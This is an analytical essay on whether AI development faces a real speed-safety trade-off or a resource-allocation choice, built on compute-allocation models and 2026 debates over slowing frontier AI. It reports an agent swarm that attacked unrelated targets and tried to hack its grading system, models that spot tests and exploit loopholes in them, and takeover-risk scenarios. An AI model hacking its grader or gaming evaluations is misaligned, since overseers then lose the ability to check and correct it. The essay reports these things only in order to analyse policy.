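# Whether speed and safety trade off in AI development, or whether the trade-off is a choice about resources

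## What speed and safety mean, and two ways one can cost the other

AI companies and their critics disagree about why making AI safe seems to slow its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that his company, Anthropic, and its rivals must improve their models more slowly because investing in risk prevention is no longer enough by itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist also called for a slowdown. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. However, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

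### The terms

Speed means how fast a company's most capable AI improves. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers one way to quantify this, by comparing a developer's rate of progress with the rate it would reach if it ignored the dangers of its own AI. A safety measure might then slow progress by, say, 20%.

A release date is a poor substitute for that measure, because a company can keep a finished model in house, and its capability can rise while customers see nothing new. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. A safety test that delays a release by a month therefore loses the company a month of sales, but it reduces speed only if it also keeps the company's own researchers from using the model, or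 takes chips and staff away from the next one.

Safety means a low chance that a system causes serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It is an outcome, and spending more on it does not always produce more of it. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, a group that models AI competition, imagines a breakthrough that lets every company cheaply align its systems, or make them behave as people intend. In this scenario, the systems on the market some years later are as risky as before, because companies have used the breakthrough to release more capable and riskier systems than they would otherwise have dared to, in order to beat their rivals. Economists call this effect risk compensation and know it from seatbelts, where it usually offsets only part of the safety benefit. The group adds that the effect disappears when companies already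 build the most capable systems they can, since extra safety cannot then lead them to build more capable ones.

The main resource in dispute is compute, or computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. The rest is used to answer customers' requests. A chip being used for safety research can't do either of the other jobs at the same time. In Gan's reference case, which he calls full speed, capability research takes 50% of compute, safety research 5% and serving customers 45%.

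Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because some of it also raises capability, an effect known as spillover. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) call for companies to publish how they use their chips, but admit that they have no crisp definition of the two categories. They count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A company that counted the same projects as safety research could report a much larger safety budget without changing its work.

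*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses "alignment tax" for any extra burden of aligning a system, and separates three kinds: a loss of performance compared with an unaligned model, the effort and expense of the work (researchers' hours, compute, and pay for human feedback), and the time before a newly trained model is aligned well enough to deploy. A richer company can meet the expense more easily, but much of the dispute is about whether it can also shorten the wait.

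### Two trade-offs in one model

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a small model in which two different reasons for the conflict appear side by side. A firm buys an amount of compute $X$ and splits it into $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety. Performance $p$ and safety $s$ then follow

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

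$A$ and $B$ are constants for how productive the firm is. The exponent $\beta$ gives the percentage rise in performance from 1% more performance compute, and $\alpha$ does the same for safety. Safety, $s$, is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster, so an $s$ of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of no disaster. The model doesn't include time, so the natural way to connect it with speed is to read $p$ as the capability a firm reaches within some fixed period.

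One source of conflict is that $X_p$ and $X_s$ add up to $X$, so each unit of compute used for safety leaves one less for performance. This is the budget trade-off, a loss of speed that arises only because resources given to safety cannot also go to capability. If $\theta$ is zero, it is the only trade-off in the model, because safety depends only on safety compute. A firm that gets new money can then spend all of it on performance without becoming less safe.

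If $\theta$ is positive, capability itself makes safety harder, which is the technical trade-off. Each 1% of extra performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by about $\theta$ percent, even if the firm takes no chips away from safety. A plausible example is the finding in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, the same testing budget can provide less assurance.

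$\theta$ can also be negative, which would mean that safety gets easier as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues think this might happen where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example of a single design choice that helps with both. When models reason in writing before they answer, they perform better and are easier to oversee. The same paper predicts that other safe designs will reduce performance. I see no reason why one value of $\theta$ should hold for every kind of harm, so the model's single number is best read as an average across many kinds.

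The equations also leave out the possibility that safety work makes the finished model worse. In them, safety work lowers performance only by taking compute. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) explicitly makes the same assumption, that more safety investment does not reduce the model's usefulness. Jensen and colleagues note that choices about how to use a system work differently. A carmaker that lets its self-driving mode run on city streets as well as highways gets more performance and takes on more risk without changing its research spending.

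Putting the first equation into the second shows what happens as a firm grows:

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}\,X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If the firm multiplies both kinds of compute by $c$ and keeps the split fixed, safety changes by a factor of $c^{\alpha-\beta\theta}$. When $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. Doubling the whole budget then raises the odds of a safe outcome by about 19% if $\theta = 0.5$ (an exponent of 0.25), and lowers them by about 16% if $\theta = 1.5$ (an exponent of −0.25). The table adds other values of $\theta$, for a firm that starts with a 90% chance of no disaster.

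| $\theta$ | Change in safety odds when the whole budget doubles | Chance of no disaster afterwards | Safety compute needed to keep the odds level if performance compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +68% | 93.8% | 0.7 times as much |
| 0 | +41% | 92.7% | no change |
| 0.5 | +19% | 91.5% | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | none | 90% | 2 times as much |
| 1.5 | −16% | 88.3% | 2.8 times as much |

All these values are illustrative. Jensen and colleagues chose 0.5 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to draw a figure, and they note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

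A firm can become safer as it grows even when there is a technical trade-off between capability and safety. At $\theta = 0.5$, capability works against safety, but the larger firm is still safer because its safety compute has also grown. Growth at a fixed split lowers safety only when $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$.

Money can still help when the trade-off is technical. At $\theta = 1.5$, a firm can hold its odds steady through any amount of growth, as long as it keeps raising the share it spends on safety. If it starts with 90 units of compute for performance and 10 for safety, then after performance compute has doubled four times, to 1,440 units, it needs 640 units for safety, and the safety share has risen from 10% to 31%. In the company's accounts, this looks like a budget trade-off that gets worse every year, so spending figures alone are not enough to tell which kind of trade-off a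 company faces. Some safety work may also take months however many chips and people a company assigns to it, and the equations do not account for that delay.

### Slack

Everything so far assumes a firm that gets as much as it can from its resources. Modeling Cooperation plots the highest performance such a firm can reach at each level of safety, a curve economists call a Pareto frontier. A firm on the curve must give up some performance to become safer, unless someone invents a better technique and pushes the curve outward. A firm below the curve has slack, so it can gain safety or speed without losing any of the other by using its resources less wastefully or improving poor practices.

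Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute but leaves 20 idle through bad scheduling. If it puts them to work at its existing split, with $\theta = 0.5$, its performance rises by 12% and its safety odds by 6%. The firm improves both speed and safety, but it can only make this gain once. A competitor whose chips were already busy can't make it at all, and still faces the full trade-off.

Real firms probably have slack. Redwood Research describes one way it arises. A company under pressure from its staff, regulators or the public may choose the safety measures that best satisfy those critics for a given cost, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. Such a company could become safer by spending the same amount differently. Casper and Mindermann found that many incidents were preventable with existing methods, which also suggests slack, but less strongly than it first appears. A known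 method can still take chips, staff or weeks of testing, so a missed fix is evidence of slack only if it would have required no extra resources.

### At what margin, over what period, and for whom

The size of the trade-off depends on how much compute a firm already devotes to safety. In the simple case where $\theta$ is zero and the firm has 100 units of compute, raising safety from 10 units to 20 improves the odds of a safe outcome by 41% and lowers performance by about 6%. Going from 50 to 60 improves the odds by under 10% and lowers performance by about 11%. People who disagree about how much performance safety takes away may be thinking of different ten-unit increases. A firm deciding whether to add safety work needs to know the effect of the next unit, and the average performance loss from all its past safety work is a poor guide to that.

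Gan assumes in his scenario that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute behind it. Under that assumption, a company that halves the share of its compute going to capability research keeps about 71% of its pace, so a 50% cut in compute slows the research by about 29%.

The answer also depends on the period considered. Safety research builds up knowledge, and in Gan's model that knowledge lowers the hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet) in every later month. A firm that looks at one quarter sees only the research it gave up, while over several years it would also see the protection. Slowing down has mixed effects in the same model. Safety researchers get longer to work before each new level of capability arrives, but people also live longer with each dangerous level, and some of the risk accumulates month by month. Another part of the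 risk comes from each step up in capability, and the firm faces that part at any pace.

One firm's trade-off can differ from the industry's. Jensen and colleagues found that if a single firm gets compute cheaply enough, it can pull so far ahead that it has plenty to spare for safety, and the chance of a disaster becomes arbitrarily small. If identical firms all get cheaper compute, safety falls whenever $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that extra resources for every firm can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms compete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can raise others to its safety standards, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Caution might not slow such a company down, but its lead could still leave everyone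 with less time.

Four views of the conflict follow from these distinctions. The first is that safety needs time that money cannot buy, so capability development must slow down while safety work catches up, as Amodei proposes. The second is that the cost in speed depends mostly on how companies divide their compute, money, staff and testing time, which they could change. The third is that safety and speed support each other, for instance because doubts about reliability keep customers from adopting AI agents, as Casper and Mindermann report. The fourth is that competition determines the choice. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that firms may prefer a slower and safer race, but rivals make it "difficult for any one company to slow down on its own".

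## The view that safety needs time that money cannot buy

People who hold this view think that hiring more researchers or buying them more chips speeds up safety work only up to a point, because some steps can't start until others have finished. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but doesn't write on its behalf, gives the basic argument in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* At each stage of AI development, he says, people need enough time to make sure that the next stage won't destroy them. He expects AI systems to help a lot, since human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but thinks it will still matter how much time those systems get.

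### Why some safety work takes calendar time

Researchers can't study a model before someone has trained it. Amodei argues that this is why a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. In his view, researchers could have done little with the extra time because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong.

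The same point can favour speed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed this argument among the reasons she had heard for not slowing down: if safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, the best plan might be to get close to it quickly, then stop and do the work.

Some faults also take a long time to appear. A company that runs a thousand copies of a model for a day has a fair chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a thousand days of use. It won't find one that appears only after a single copy has worked for three weeks, or only when a model has a real opportunity to do harm. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who writes that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

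Outside reviewers and governments need time as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models have gone from hardly being able to program to producing most of the code at the leading AI companies. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says a US agency usually takes 12 to 24 months to write a rule, because it must publish a draft, collect comments and answer them. If that is right, a single rule can take a quarter to a half of the period Amodei describes, not counting any lawsuits.

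These delays put a floor under the time that safety work takes. Let $S$ be the months of work that must happen in sequence, and $W$ the months that one team would need for everything else. With $n$ teams, the total is

$$T = S + \frac{W}{n}.$$

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs on more processors. If $S$ is 4 months and $W$ is 8, one team needs 12 months, two need 8, four need 6 and ten need 4.8, and no number of teams can finish in under 4 months.

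Suppose the company wants to finish this work on each model before it trains a stronger one. If it plans to train a stronger model every six months, four teams are enough, and safety costs the company money but causes no delay. If it plans to train one every three months, no budget is enough, and the company must either slow down or train the next model before the safety work is finished. The first view therefore depends on how $S$ compares with the gap between models, and no one appears to have measured $S$.

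### Amodei's proposal

Amodei argued in September 2026 that capabilities were starting to outrun safety work, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them.

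The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He therefore wants companies to pace their work. They would keep training models, but would take long enough to align and safeguard them, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

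1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

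Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development by itself, so the time for safety work would have to come from the other two steps.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. He has better evidence for a narrower point, that researchers now have models worth studying. That is also a reason to increase safety budgets, since more researchers could learn from the same models sooner. To show that time is the scarce input, he would need to show that additional researchers would soon be waiting for one another's results.

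Other insiders share his worry. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours. Two months earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

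The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A person could sign and still think it was too early to use those tools. Deseret News (2026), which counted 1,376 signatures by August, overstated the request when it summarised the letter as a call to slow development until humans can ensure control.

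The letter is good evidence that many senior people expect to run short of time, but weak evidence that money couldn't help. Mowshowitz reproduces a count that puts the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. He endorses the letter, yet he thinks the companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and would gain from moving resources into it. His position is closer to the view that the trade-off is a choice about resources than to the view that safety needs time that money cannot buy.

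### One year or ten

The AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk "very small" will take many years of slowdown, and that a year or two is far too short, as Lifland (2026) writes for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Its members don't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research. The group wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Larsen, speaking of the proposal, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

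The one-year and ten-year figures differ partly because they reflect different standards. Amodei expects the extra time to reduce risk greatly. A fall from 40% to 10% would be a great reduction, but 10% is not very small. The decade also has purposes other than alignment, so it is not an estimate of how long alignment research takes. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, list two: spreading AI's benefits and keeping a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

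*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives example figures that help explain why the group wants an international deal. They cover the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which would last 18 months at full speed. At that speed, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75%. If the US did the most it could alone, limiting the risk its companies may take while staying ahead of China, the chance would fall to about 40%, which is still very dangerous. The group says it is highly uncertain and chose the numbers only for illustration.

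The group agrees with Amodei that the value of extra time depends on when it comes. It expects a month gained late, when AI is close to superhuman, to be worth more than a month gained now, because the danger of moving too fast is greater then and smarter AI systems can do more of the safety work. This counts against slowing down simply by placing a constant cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capability research, since most of the time gained that way comes while AI is still relatively weak.

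Modest measures may also gain less time than people expect. In November, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland reports that, in the group's model, this would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, with high uncertainty. Amodei's other measures would have to provide more than half of one extra year.

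### The case for accepting more risk

Many people who oppose a slowdown object to its consequences, without claiming that safety is quick or cheap. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let adversaries with no such qualms catch up. President Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that he sees tighter safety rules as a threat to America's lead over China. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on. According to 吕 (2026), *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he told Trump by phone from a conference stage that a slowdown would not be allowed to happen.

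Carlsmith favours building the means to slow down, but he gives an example that shows the argument about China at its strongest. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if a less careful rival does. If the rival will rush whatever you do, rushing yourself is safer, and if humanity survives, you also prefer the world in which your country got there first. The argument works even if rushing is extremely dangerous. It fails if the rival would slow down too, because the chance of extinction in the example then falls to 10%.

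Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. So he and Sacks disagree partly about how much of the lead is safe to use up. The AI Futures Project adds that each month of American delay would shrink the lead by less than a month, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, and a slowdown would leave them less to copy.

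Delay also postpones benefits, such as the new cures and abundant robotic labour that the blog Noahpinion mentions. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce risk to be justified. About 60 million people die each year. If safe, advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the people now alive. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would save more people now alive than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by nearly 4 points. The case for delay would be stronger if the calculation included future generations and weaker if it included the chance that a rival takes the lead.

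By this measure, someone who takes Amodei's fears seriously should accept a delay of a year or two even if it meant losing many cures, while someone who puts the total risk at a tenth of a percent should not accept even one year. Some of the critics are closer to the second position. 吕 reports that Trump dismissed the panic about AI during the call with Huang, and that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, mocked Amodei for having considered GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, too dangerous to release in full. These critics see little safety to gain by waiting, so their opposition is little evidence about whether safety work takes time.

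Money may also influence both sides. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that a refusal would reveal "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and high safety standards could be a heavier burden on smaller competitors than on Anthropic. Nvidia gains when companies buy more chips.

### Whether AI researchers can shorten the sequence

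Extra teams can't reduce $S$, but better choices of experiment can. If one researcher needs five rounds of experiments to find an answer and a better researcher needs two, the better one finishes sooner on the same hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models make such choices.

The study used eight open-ended problems in AI research. For each problem, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. The experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard for judging the models.

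The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because the experiments ran in sequence, twice the efficiency means reaching the same score in half the chip time. AI can therefore shorten some work that extra staff cannot. Jaffe and Sherburn also explain that more chips are a poor substitute for time because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

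This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models now reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers have not improved as quickly.

It is less clear how far the gain carries over to safety research. The TasteVal problems include making models resist adversarial prompts, which is safety work, but every problem comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from chance. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified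 contained a component new to the literature.

Much safety research, such as forecasting the risks of future systems, has no reliable score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the judgements of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* puts human agreement at about 77%. The margin of error for each model is around 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance.

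The same help also speeds up capability research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because real AI research uses far more chips and has less reliable measures of progress.

The effect on the trade-off depends on how much of the safety work and how much of the capability work AI can shorten. Suppose that the company with a four-month safety sequence and a new model every six months spends half of the sequence on experiments and half on long observation and outside review. If AI makes the experiments 2.3 times as fast, the sequence takes about 2.9 months. If AI speeds up all of the capability work by the same factor, the gap between models falls to 2.6 months, and the company can no longer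 keep up, even with the faster experiments. But capability work also has fixed delays, such as the weeks that a large training run takes. If those delays take up half of the six months, the gap falls only to 4.3 months, and a large enough safety staff can still keep up.

A government could try to direct AI's help with research towards safety. The AI Futures Project suggests that for AI research, companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, ideally with exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring. Auditors would have to decide which projects qualify, and the group expects most research to mix safety and capability. If the exceptions proved too complex or too easy to abuse, the group would drop them, and safety researchers would have to use the older models too.

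## The view that budgets decide how much speed safety costs

People who hold this view think managers largely decide how much speed a company gives up for safety. A company that wants more chips for safety research can take them from capability research, which slows that research. If it instead uses chips that were serving customers, or buys new ones with profit or investors' money, capability research continues on schedule.

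Suppose a company with 100 units of compute uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. To raise safety to 14.8% of the total without taking compute from the other uses, it needs about 11.5 more units. If its stock of chips doubles every six months, that is about four weeks of growth. Using new capital to buy these chips for safety keeps capability research on its previous schedule. But if the pace of research grows with the square root of its compute, giving the new chips to capability research instead would have made that research about 11% faster.

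### The case for spending more

In November 2026, Amodei argued in general terms that developers can change the risk, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

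Holding a model back takes time, though, and the same essay calls for slower development. The argument supports the claim that companies can change the risk, but not that they can do so without slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good management and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

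In a well-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argue this partly because safety research is neglected. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and they suggest that more work may well make progress because researchers have done comparatively little on many of the open problems.

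Bengio and colleagues don't promise that money will be enough. Some of the safety problems may need breakthroughs, and in their view nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. Companies can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more compute, but that doesn't solve the safety problems, which need their own research. Bengio and colleagues also ask governments to prepare to halt development if worrying capabilities appear, so the budget is one part of their larger plan.

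Besides preventing serious harm, the one-third target would cover work on bias, on representing the values of different populations, and on defending society against other people's AI. A company could therefore meet the target while spending much less than a third on keeping its own models under control.

### How a compute budget turns into months and risk

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out what a change in the budget would do to both speed and risk. His model covers the period from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company divides its compute into a share $x$ for capability research, $s$ for safety research and $i$ for customers:

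$$x + s + i = 1.$$

Capability, $F$, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its monthly rate of growth is

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}.$$

$K$ is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research done with a model of capability $F$, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research.

Because of the exponent of one half, the pace from compute alone doubles every 12 months when total compute doubles every 6. To reach the end, a company must accumulate a fixed amount of research. In suitable units, a company at full speed has accumulated $2^{18/12} - 1 \approx 1.83$ by month 18. A company with research share $x$ therefore finishes in month $T$, where

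$$\sqrt{\frac{x}{0.5}}\,\left(2^{T/12} - 1\right) = 1.83.$$

If the company halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root is 0.707. Then $2^{T/12}$ must equal $1 + 1.83/0.707$, or 3.59, so $T$ is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays the company by only 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if its total compute never grew. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company reaches the later stages with more chips than the faster one had there.

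The answer doesn't depend heavily on the square root. With an exponent of 0.3, the same method gives a delay of 2.9 months, and with an exponent of 1, so that half the compute means half the pace, it gives 5.4 months. Much deeper cuts cause long delays. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. That makes the effective research share 10%, for which Gan's formula gives an end date of 28.2 months, a delay of about 10 months. The group intends that delay, since it proposes these limits to slow development.

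The other half of the model connects safety research with risk. Safety knowledge, $S$, grows each month by

$$\dot S = \sigma\left(\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the monthly gain when safety has 5% of compute. Half of that gain needs no compute of its own, because the company learns some things simply by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so four times the share makes learning 50% faster overall. The hazard is

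$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$h$ is the danger of spending a month at a given level of capability, and $k$ is the danger of each step up to a higher one. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both, and the hazard halves each time $S$ rises by 0.69. $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

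### Taking the chips from customers

In Gan's main comparison, the company raises safety from 5% to 14.8% of its compute and cuts the customers' share from 45% to 35.2%. Capability research keeps its 50%, so the company reaches every capability level on the original date. Safety knowledge grows 36% faster, and by the last month the hazard is 43% lower than it would have been. The total hazard, $H$, falls from 1.39 to 0.86, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

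Customers lose about 22% of their compute. This reduces the value of the service to them by 11.5%, under the model's assumption that the last units of compute they receive are worth half as much to them as the average unit.

The company does better still if it makes the same sacrifice early. In the best plan Gan found, more than a third of compute goes to safety at the start, and the share then falls in steps, reaching 5% again when the company is halfway to the final level of capability. The chance of catastrophe is then 51%, again with no delay. What the company learns early reduces the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less, because they give up chips while the company has fewer of them and its models are weaker.

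However, the "early" period takes up most of the time. Progress accelerates so much in this scenario that the company is only halfway to the final level at about month 15. The second half takes three months and carries three quarters of the danger. A simpler plan, with safety at 25.8% for about the first 12 months and 5% after that, does almost as well, leaving a risk of 52.1%.

### When capability research should pay

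Taking the chips from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but prolongs people's exposure to each dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of longer exposure. At the 14.8% safety share, one more percentage point of compute for safety reduces the hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than from customers. Taking it from capability research delays progress by 0.11 months, or about three days.

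This delay also makes customers wait for better models, and possibly for more chips. Once the company reaches the final level, it no longer needs capability research, which frees those chips. If customers can use them at once, their share rises to 95%. Each month of delay then deprives them of a lot of computing power, so they lose less if the chips for safety come from their current service instead of from capability research. If the freed chips suit only training, customers lose much less from delay. The best fixed plan is then to leave customers at 45%, cut capability research to 40.7% and give 14.3% to safety. The risk is 54.8%, and the work finishes 1.2 months late.

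The answer also depends on how much compute capability research starts with. If research uses more than about 64% of compute at full speed, it should give up chips for safety whatever happens to those chips at the end. A percentage point is a smaller fraction of a large research share, so losing it causes less delay, and customers have so little compute that each point they lose matters more to them. If research uses less than about 42%, customers should give up the chips instead, even if they could never use the ones that research frees. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as putting the company above the 64% threshold, although the accounts group research with service to free users and the company's internal use.

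Larger safety programmes also shift the balance towards capability research. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best plans that change the shares in up to twelve steps. The figures in brackets are the longest delay to any level of capability.

| Value of service that customers give up | Only customers supply chips | Research may also supply chips, and customers can use the chips it frees at the end | Research may also supply chips, and customers can't use the chips it frees at the end |
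|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% (no delay) | 51.0% (0.01 months) | 50.1% (0.5 months) |
| 34.5% | 36.0% (no delay) | 33.9% (1.0 month) | 28.2% (2.3 months) |
| 69.1% | 30.0% (no delay) | 21.1% (2.8 months) | 14.5% (5.1 months) |

Slowing capability research reduces the risk by less than one further percentage point when customers give up 11.5% of their service, but by 9 to 16 points when they give up 69.1%, because few chips are then left to take from customers. Even in this model, a company that wants a very low risk has to accept some delay.

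Gan's equations also show the effect of applying the one-third proposal to compute. A company that left capability research at 50% of its compute would need 25% for safety, leaving 25% for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be about 46%, with no delay, and customers would lose about a quarter of the value of their service. If the company took the chips from capability research instead, the split would be 36.7% for capability, 18.3% for safety and 45% for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be about 47%, and the work would finish 1.8 months late. The two versions are almost equally safe, so the company can choose between reducing service and delaying the work.

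### Where the risk figures come from

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, and nobody has measured them. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. He chose the 50%, 5% and 45% split and the tenfold rise in research productivity himself.

The most important assumption is how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project gave a 40% risk for a US limit on companies' risk. Gan treated that figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and set the productivity of safety research to match. He notes that this choice makes safety research productive. By the last month at full speed, a 5% safety share has removed about four fifths of the hazard that would exist without safety knowledge.

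If safety research is half as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the risk at full speed is 94%, and moving chips from customers to safety reduces it only to 88%. If the research is a quarter as productive, the same move reduces the risk from 98% to 97%. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the company reaches the final level of capability. If the danger instead continues at the same rate and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a catastrophe is almost certain with or without the extra spending. But if the risk at full speed is 25%, the best early plan reduces it to 14%.

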